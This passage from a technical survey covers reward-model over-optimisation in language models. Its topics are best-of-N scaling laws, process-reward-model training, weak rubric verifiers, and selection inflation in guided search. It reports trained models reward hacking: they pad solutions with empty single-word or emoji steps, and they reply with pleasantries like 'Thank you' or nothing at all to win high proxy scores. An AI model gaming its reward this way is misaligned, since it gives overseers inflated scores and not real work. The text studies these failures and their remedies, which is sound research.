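The first 16 samples give 79% of the largest possible gain. Taking 43 times as many samples as at the peak loses only 7% of that gain, because $d$ grows with the square root of $\log N$. The gain would not return to zero until $d = 5$, at roughly 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger $d$, since its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing limited it.

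Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Penalising KL divergence acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

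### Why the gold reward turns down

Noise alone doesn't explain the peak. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. The other half is selection inflation, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality because it was chosen for its high score. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy score does, however large the noise.

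Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to a distribution shift that the optimisation itself causes. For example, a proxy may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and strong selection then finds answers so long that the rule no longer holds. This is a plausible interpretation of $b$, but the fitted curves can't distinguish such a shift from noise with a different distribution.

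In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) deliberately built the downturn into their experiment. They sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. As N increased, the gold reward from best-of-N rose and then fell. They also tried a softer rule that selects each sample with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. When the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses and $\lambda$ was well chosen, this rule gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. Finding that $\lambda$ requires a set of responses with known gold rewards.

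Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general bound on the damage. They compare best-of-N with some better policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

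where $\varepsilon^2$ is the proxy's mean squared error on the original policy's responses. $C$ is large when the original policy seldom writes the responses that $\pi^*$ favours. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. In the odd-layout example, the flaw adds about 0.001 to $\varepsilon^2$, so the second term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, at N = 1,000.

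The bound is lowest near $N = (2C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises this N by only 59% and lowers the bound by 37%. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in the worst case. They propose an alternative whose shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N but levelled off with the alternative.

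The bound covers the worst case, in which the errors are in the rare responses that a large search will find. If the errors are independent normal noise, $\varepsilon$ can be just as large, but the gold reward never falls. A proxy's average error on ordinary samples therefore predicts over-optimisation poorly, and its accuracy on the responses it scores highest is more informative.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the expected gold reward changes direction at most once as N grows, which would make the best N easy to find. They claim it holds for any bounded gold reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected gold reward is then 0.22 at N = 2, 0.09 at N = 8, 0.70 at N = 255 and below 0.01 at N = 5,000, so it peaks twice. The conclusion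 does hold for best-of-N if the average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is often a reasonable assumption, but a developer who sees one peak and concludes there are no others is relying on it.

### How the peak depends on training data

The 2022 experiments also varied the amount of training data, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a pattern using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. They repeated the experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, and with a reweighting of responses that imitates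 reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

The peak gain fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, with clean labels and best-of-N, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a fit in $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The last two are clearly wrong. The choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ is less certain, since they fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, and $\log M$ fitted very slightly better with noisy labels. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the two larger proxies. If that form is right, the gain grows slowly with more data, because 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%.

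Aouad and colleagues derive the same form from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the limit on KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Raising $K$ far beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit. For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$, so the largest useful N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

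The bound levels off at large $K$ but never falls. To show that a policy can come close to it, the proof uses a proxy that equals the expected gold reward given the data. Such a proxy is right on average even about the responses it ranks highest, so it cannot be over-optimised. The theory therefore explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. In the experiment, every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains could therefore come from more comparisons or from more varied prompts.

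### Training on summed step scores

Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the policy already writes, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can make a rare flaw common. Step scores make this easier because the usual training objective is the sum of all the rewards in a chain. If every step score is positive, each extra step adds to the total, whatever the step contains.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on summed PRM scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Training on the final-answer reward alone raised that to 30.6%, while adding the PRM scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write large numbers of short steps, some of them a single word or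 an emoji. In one chain, about the tenth term of a number sequence, the first five steps scored between 0.98 and 0.93, and the last three, which had no real content, scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The chain's total reward was 146.42, so it must have had well over a hundred steps, since no step can score above 1.

One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never receive a positive reward. Another gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, so the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, regardless of how much text follows. With both remedies, the PRM no longer harmed training, but it added little on this model. Accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on final answers alone.

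Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum, so that a chain is worth only as much as its worst step. They multiply each step's reward $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest rewards,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i,$$

and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. As the constant $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step, and the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum of the old ones. Padding no longer pays, but a different shortcut does, as these invented scores show.

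| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| Full solution and ten empty steps | the same, then 0.20 ten times | 4.60 | 0.20 |
| One polite sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum is highest for the padded solution, and the minimum is highest for the response that attempts nothing.

Training followed much the same pattern. When Cheng and colleagues used the sum on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training collapsed at step 25. Planning steps in the model's reasoning scored higher than solving steps, which pushed the model towards planning without solving. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on final answers.

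At around step 270, the process reward model (PRM) reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The PRM scores each step without the text that follows, so it could not penalise a pleasantry for being the entire response. Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

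A better step reward doesn't remove every risk. Singh and colleagues, who computed step rewards from fresh rollouts, found that giving those rewards a small weight made no measurable difference after equal numbers of updates, while a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. Even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, an independent estimate showed that the step reward still pointed in the direction that raises accuracy. With the large weight, the policy's outputs became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the runs with a small weight. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation, though the case is less clear than that of the polite replies, where the proxy and gold rewards visibly diverged.

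### Training with unreliable verifiers

For open-ended questions, developers often have a language model (the verifier) check each response against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how accurate the verifier needs to be.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using up to twelve verifiers, and had three frontier models judge the results. Policies trained with one inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average within 1.0 point of those trained with the best verifier, and the grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the frontier judges. The 1.0-point gap is somewhat optimistic because the team picked Gemma after seeing the results. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy gave policies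 that scored within 2.7 points of the best on average, but 6.2 points lower on one set of medical tasks.

A verifier's agreement with the judges only weakly predicted how well the policy trained with it would score. GPT oss 20B agreed with the judges more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on that set, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Training with the least accurate verifier made the smallest model worse, and so did training with Qwen3 8B, even though Qwen3 8B agreed with the judges fairly well.

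Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the verifier's mistakes during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak verifier, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

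The weak verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. At its peak, the policy trained with the weak verifier scored only 2.3 points below the other policy's final score, which is within the range of average losses that Plesner and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it suggests that training with a weak verifier can improve a policy nearly as much as training with a good one, then make it worse if training continues. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, which can't show whether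 a verifier's errors multiply as the policy changes.

The direction of the errors probably matters as well. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, measured against the panel. A policy can learn to get credit it doesn't deserve, for example by covering only half of a two-part criterion, while wrongful rejections mostly slow its learning.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a strong verifier can't make up for a poor rubric. In their comparison, the rubric itself is the proxy. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

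### Proxy scores along the chain

In the clear cases of over-optimisation above, the proxy score rises while the gold reward falls. Both are measured as N or training time changes, not from one step of a chain to the next. Over-optimisation therefore does not by itself predict that the proxy score will fall within a chain.

Choosing among finished chains by their last score can even make the score appear to rise at the end. In the earlier example of two equally good prefixes with noisy scores, the winner's score averaged 0.65 although its true value was 0.60. Suppose the candidates are instead finished chains whose true value was also 0.60 one step earlier, and the noise in that earlier score is unrelated to the noise in the last one. The earlier score averages 0.60 because it wasn't used to choose the winner, so the selected chain seems to improve by 0.05 in its last step.

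Scores can fall along a chain when the objective rewards something other than a high score at the end. In the number-sequence chain, the scores drop from 0.98 to 0.13 while their sum rises past 146, because even a low positive score adds to it. Training on the minimum discourages a low-scoring ending, since a single low score reduces the value of the whole chain. Scores can also fall after a search selects an unfinished prefix, because the prefix's high score may be partly luck that doesn't last through the steps that follow.

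## Selecting the best-scoring prefix at every step

A guided search keeps the prefixes with the highest scores, so it favours prefixes whose scores are too high by chance as well as prefixes that are good. If this upward error shrinks as the chain grows, the score falls even when the reasoning is no worse than before. Whether it shrinks depends on how noisy the scorer is, how many prefixes compete and whether the search keeps selecting.

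### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search samples eight next steps, and all eight lengthened prefixes have a true quality of 0.6. The scorer is unbiased, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores is still too high on average, because the search picks the prefix whose error raises its score the most. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.42 standard deviations as the average maximum of eight normal draws, so the winner's expected score is 0.6 + 1.42 × 0.1, or about 0.74. A second, equally accurate scorer, with errors independent of the first's, would give the same prefix an expected score of 0.60. The difference of 0.14 is the selection inflation.

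Inflation grows with the number of candidates, but each additional candidate adds less. The expected winning score is 0.66 with two candidates, 0.70 with four, 0.74 with eight and 0.78 with sixteen.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the effect in Q-learning, where a program learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the best action available next. If $n$ actions are equally good and the noise is spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by

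$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has $\varepsilon = 0.173$, which gives 0.135 for eight actions. Normal noise gives 0.142, so the shape of the noise makes little difference here.

Q-learning then uses the inflated maximum as the training target for the previous action, so the error can compound. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's simulations, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. A search with a fixed PRM doesn't compound errors this way, because the PRM's scores never become training targets.

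James Smith and Robert Winkler studied the same problem in decision analysis in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. An analyst who always recommends the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $s_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $q_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

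$$s_{i^*} - q_{i^*} \;\ge\; s_{i^*} - q_{i'} \;\ge\; s_{i'} - q_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one because no estimate is higher than $s_{i^*}$. The last expression is the error in an unbiased estimate. This error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof does not require normal or independent noise.

Inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 article gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. For prefixes of quality 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with the same noise as before, these figures imply an inflation of 0.054, compared with 0.085 for three equal prefixes, and the best prefix is selected 73% of the time. With qualities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the inflation is 0.021. Because of a simulation error, the 2006 figures were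 equivalent to 0.022 and 0.005, so inflation falls more slowly than the original article indicated as the gaps in quality widen.

Errors shared by all eight prefixes reduce the inflation of the winning score. If the noise moved all eight scores up or down together, it would inflate the winner's score no more than the others. Prefixes that differ only in their last step probably share much of their error. If half the noise variance is common to all eight, the inflation falls from 0.142 to 0.101. The shared error still matters when the search compares these prefixes with descendants of a different prefix.

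### Selecting again after each step

Suppose the search keeps the winner, samples eight next steps from it, keeps the best-scoring of those, and repeats. If every prefix still has a true quality of 0.6 and the noise in its score is unrelated to the noise in its parent's, the noise that raised the parent's score does not carry over, but the new selection raises the score by the same amount on average. The selected prefix's score therefore averages 0.74 after every step, always 0.14 above its true quality.

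Repeated selection therefore doesn't lower scores by itself, and it can hide how far quality has fallen. If true quality fell to 0.5, perhaps because the scorer's target is whether the chain is correct so far, the displayed score would still be 0.64.

If quality stays constant, the displayed score falls only when the inflation shrinks. The table starts from the same eight candidates and changes one thing at a time.

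| Change | Noise (standard deviation) | Competing candidates | Expected score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Noise shrinks | 0.03 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Fewer candidates compete | 0.10 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Selection stops | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Noise in the scores may well shrink with depth, since later prefixes contain more evidence about the outcome. The number of distinct prefixes to choose from can drop when some chains finish early or when the policy writes the same next step several times. Selection stops if the search reaches its budget and the policy finishes the chain on its own.

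In practice, as noted earlier, some of a prefix's error probably carries over to the next step. Let $\rho$ be the share that does, and let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. If the total noise in an unselected score stays at $\sigma$, the expected inflation $e_t$ after step $t$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and eight candidates, the displayed score rises from 0.74 to 0.79, 0.82 and 0.83 over the first four steps, and would level off near 0.85 if selection continued. The score rises because each selection adds new luck while some of the old luck remains. If selection stops after the fourth step, the next three scores average 0.72, 0.66 and 0.63. Errors shared between successive prefixes delay the fall and can produce a rise before it, even though the quality of the reasoning does not change.

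Real candidates also differ in quality. If the eight candidates' true qualities vary as much as the noise does, half of the winner's lead is real, as in the earlier example with equal variances. The winner's expected score is then 0.80 and its expected quality 0.70. If selection stops there, the score falls by 0.10 on average, but this doesn't mean the selection was useless, because it still raised expected quality by 0.10.

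### A test for selection inflation

To find out how much of a fall comes from selection, researchers can score the selected prefixes again with an independent scorer and do the same for prefixes from chains that the policy wrote without any search. Let $s$ be the score that guided the search and $s'$ the independent one. The estimated inflation after $t$ steps is

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[s - s'] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unselected}}[s - s'].$$

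The subtraction removes any constant difference between the two scorers at that depth. Suppose the guiding score on selected prefixes falls from 0.74 to 0.64 while the independent score on them stays at 0.60, and both scorers give unselected prefixes 0.60 throughout. $I_t$ then falls from 0.14 to 0.04, and this drop of 0.10 accounts for the whole decline in the guiding score. If the guiding score fell just as much on unselected prefixes, $I_t$ would stay level and selection would not be the cause. If both scorers' averages fell only on selected prefixes, the most likely explanation would be a real loss of quality.

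The unselected prefixes used for comparison have to come from separate chains, because rejected candidates in the same search extend prefixes selected at earlier steps and may carry over the chance errors that raised those prefixes' scores.

The test has a precedent in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), which keeps two sets of value estimates and uses one to pick an action and the other to value it. Van Hasselt showed that this approach sometimes underestimates the value of the best action, because the action it picks isn't always the best one and even an accurate estimate of its value can be below the maximum. This isn't a problem for selected prefixes, as the test measures only the quality of the prefix that the search kept.

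A scorer with independent errors is hard to find. Two PRMs trained on the same public dataset are likely to overrate some of the same prefixes, so using one to check the other would underestimate the inflation. Fresh rollouts avoid this problem, as do human labels when the score measures whether a prefix is correct so far.

### How much harm independent noise can do

Inflation matters less if it affects only the displayed number and not the choice. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that it also limits how wide a beam search should be. Their model has one correct candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by $\Delta$, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from selection among $n-1$ draws, which adds roughly

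$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

to its expected score. The correct candidate is a single draw and gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to the gap $\Delta$ gives what Dalal and colleagues call the largest useful pool,

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Their searches keep $k$ prefixes and sample $k$ continuations of each, which gives $k^2$ candidates. The largest useful width is therefore $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down. A gap of one standard deviation allows a width of 1, which means no search. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations allows a width of 4, and a gap of 3 allows a width of 9.

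The square-root formula is an approximation for large pools and overstates the bonus in small ones. The exact values below come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Width | Wrong candidates | Approximate bonus | Exact bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.48σ | 0.85σ |
| 3 | 8 | 2.04σ | 1.42σ |
| 4 | 15 | 2.33σ | 1.74σ |

With the exact averages, a gap of 2.33σ would allow a pool of about 62 candidates instead of 16, or a width of 7 instead of 4. Dalal and colleagues derive the pool limit from the simple formula for the bonus, though they also give a more accurate one.

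The limit also doesn't mark the point where search becomes harmful. If the worse of two candidates wins, swapping their errors would make the better one win, because it would then have the winning error on top of a higher quality. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the better candidate wins at least as often as the worse one. Independent noise of equal spread can therefore never make selection worse than a random draw from the same pool, which is what a policy makes when it writes a chain without search.

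For example, with a gap of one standard deviation, the formula allows fewer than three candidates. In a pool of 16 with one correct candidate, the correct one scores highest about 26% of the time, while a random draw would pick it 6% of the time. The chance of choosing correctly falls as the pool grows only because the model assumes that every added candidate is wrong. Dalal and colleagues intend this as a worst case.

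The experiment used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two scorers were Math-Shepherd's PRM and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Each policy measured the perplexity of its own reasoning, and the search kept the most predictable chains. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects and three runs.

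| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

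With the PRM, accuracy showed no lasting decline in the tested range. Mistral's accuracy dipped at width 3, by less than its standard error of 3.6 points, and recovered at width 4. The experiment therefore doesn't locate a turning point for the PRM. The team didn't test larger widths because width 4 already took about a week of GPU time for one subject and one run.

With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so the declines are suggestive but not certain. If they are real, independent noise of equal spread can't explain them. Perplexity would have to favour wrong chains systematically, perhaps because repetitive or formulaic text is easy to predict.

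Dalal and colleagues say that their formula correctly predicts the results, with a largest useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. But they inferred these widths from the accuracies, without measuring $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ for either scorer. They also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search but wrongly at width 4, and found that the wrong chains consistently had the better perplexity scores. This is weak evidence of harm from inflation, since a search that selects for a score will usually find higher-scoring chains whether they are right or wrong.

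Their practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. A developer can compare width 2 with width 1 on a small set of problems and look at the margins between the top two scores. In biology, 44% of the perplexity margins were below 0.1, and one search rejected a correct chain by a margin of 0.009. Small margins can also mean that the candidates are equally good, so comparing widths is the better guide.

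### The risk at each step and over a whole chain

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models a search over many steps in which several candidates can be correct. It divides the candidates into $N^*$ viable prefixes and $N^-$ non-viable ones, and splits each score into value, bias and noise. It assumes that the bias has a fixed limit, the noise is normal and independent across candidates, and neither the limit nor the noise grows with depth.

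Their bound uses a cut-off. A search that keeps only the top prefix must go wrong if every viable prefix scores below the cut-off and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. If $\lambda$ sets the height of the cut-off, the chance of a wrong choice is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^*}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right].$$

$\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $u$. $\Gamma$ is the largest lead, in value plus bias, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets an unusually lucky score. The bracket is the chance that some non-viable prefix gets a score lucky enough to make up a lead of $\Gamma$. The inequality holds for every $\lambda$, so the tightest bound comes from the $\lambda$ that maximises the expression.

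With two viable prefixes, six non-viable ones and a lead of $\Gamma = \sigma$, the bound is about 17%. It rises to 35% if only one of the eight is viable, and falls to 0.4% if two are viable and the lead is $3\sigma$. A search is therefore most vulnerable when a weak policy produces few viable steps and the scorer barely separates them from the rest.

The actual risk can be much higher than this lower bound. In the 17% example, if the lead is the same for every pair, the search chooses a non-viable prefix about 39% of the time, compared with 75% for a random draw. As in Dalal and colleagues' model, the noise limits the benefit of selection without making it harmful.

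Keeping more prefixes makes the search safer, because a beam of width $w$ loses every viable prefix only if at least $w$ non-viable ones outscore them all. In the same example, widening the beam from one prefix to two lowers the bound from 17% to 7%. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of including a viable step, but it also adds non-viable steps that could score highly by chance.

Small risks compound over a long chain. If every step carries a 2% chance of losing all viable prefixes, the chance of losing them at some point in 20 steps is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. Joo and Klabjan give a more general version, which multiplies the chances of keeping a viable prefix at each step. As noted earlier, nearly every prefix is viable in the strict sense, so the calculation is more useful if "non-viable" means that the policy would almost never recover. It then overstates the risk somewhat, because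 the policy sometimes does recover.

Risk also compounds in unguided chains. A policy that makes a fatal error on 5% of steps fails on 64% of 20-step chains, so a guided search with a 2% risk per step would be a large improvement. In their abstract, Joo and Klabjan say that non-viable prefixes are more likely to get spuriously high scores at greater depth. Under their assumptions, however, the noise at a single step stays the same or shrinks with depth, and only the chance that the search has gone wrong at least once has to grow. If the number of candidates is fixed and errors don't carry over, the same assumption implies that selection inflation also stays level or shrinks, and any shrinkage would lower the displayed scores.

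They also added random noise to a PRM's scores during a beam search on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 12.7% of its original value, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 16.9%. Noise that large should make selection close to random. The modest loss fits the swap argument that independent noise can remove the benefit of a search but can't make the search worse than unguided sampling.

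### Searches that fall behind as they grow

Several experiments have found that a wider search does worse than a simpler method. An early example, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a PRM trained on rollouts. Each method could sample up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N.

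The loss was mostly on easy problems, where beam search got worse with more samples. On fairly hard problems it stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest neither method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM is mostly right about easy problems, so further selection mainly amplifies its remaining errors. A loss of variety could also contribute, because a beam's solutions can share an early mistake. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so the shared mistake can produce a high total for a wrong answer that would score lower than the correct one among independent samples.

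The selected text points to systematic errors, since random noise would not repeatedly favour the same kinds of text. Some searches produced repetitive steps with little content at the end of a solution, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues also let the policy write up to three more steps before the PRM scored a candidate. This generally did worse than the other methods with the same compute budget, partly because the extra steps used up that budget.

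Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the losses in more detail. They tested two 7-billion-parameter policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and scored prefixes with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels or a value model trained to predict the final outcome. The search kept $b$ prefixes and sampled eight continuations of each. They compared the search's $b$ finished solutions with $b$ independent samples by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

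The search did better than independent sampling when $b$ was 1 and worse when $b$ was 32. The next table gives its lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems of increasing difficulty. The last column shows the results when the training data left out level 5 problems, the hardest ones.

| Scorer | b | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
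| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search sampled eight continuations for every prefix it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text, yet it still did worse. But coverage favours independent samples, which explore different approaches, while the solutions in a beam often descend from a few early prefixes. Coverage also counts a correct solution that nobody has picked out. A user who needs a single answer still has to choose one of the 32, so the deficits overstate the practical loss. Yu and colleagues note that Math-Shepherd's data are noisy and lack some labels, which may explain why the PRM did worse than the value model.

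When a search with the value model found no correct solution, they attributed the failure to selection 77% to 89% of the time, because the search had valid prefixes available and dropped them all. A prefix counted as valid if it had a hard label of 1, meaning that at least one of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached a correct answer. A MATH prefix with a 5% chance of success per rollout would therefore count as valid more than half the time. In some of these selection failures, the search dropped prefixes that would probably have failed anyway.

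Their analysis of the first selection excludes the effects of later steps. As the number of candidates increased to 256, the share of problems with at least one valid first step among them kept growing, but the share for which the scorers kept a valid step grew only slightly, levelled off or fell. The scorers also failed more often when fewer of the candidates were valid, as would be expected from Joo and Klabjan's bound.

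The clearest evidence against independent noise comes from a remedy Yu and colleagues tried. They drew prefixes at random, with probabilities that depended only weakly on the value model's scores, instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring prefixes out of 64. At the weakest setting, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, a prefix with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. This nearly random choice kept a valid prefix more often than the ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problems from levels left out of training. By the swap argument, independent noise could not produce this result. A more likely explanation is that the ranking filled the beam with similar prefixes that the value model overrated for the same reason, while random draws kept more variety.

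The scorer and the policy both affect whether search is worthwhile. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, search improved considerably with larger budgets when Skywork's or Qwen's PRMs guided it, but did worse than a majority vote with Math-Shepherd's PRM. Dalal and colleagues reported gains with the same Math-Shepherd PRM, but they compared search with a single sample, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote. Among Qwen policies from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, search beat best-of-N for the small models but did worse for the large ones.

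All these comparisons measure accuracy or coverage, so they don't establish how scores change along a selected chain. They suggest that the errors a search selects are often systematic, and systematic errors should last longer than random ones. If a scorer overrates a particular kind of mistake, prefixes containing it can keep their high scores through many rounds of selection, until the mistake becomes obvious and the scores drop sharply.

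## Choosing among candidates when scores drift

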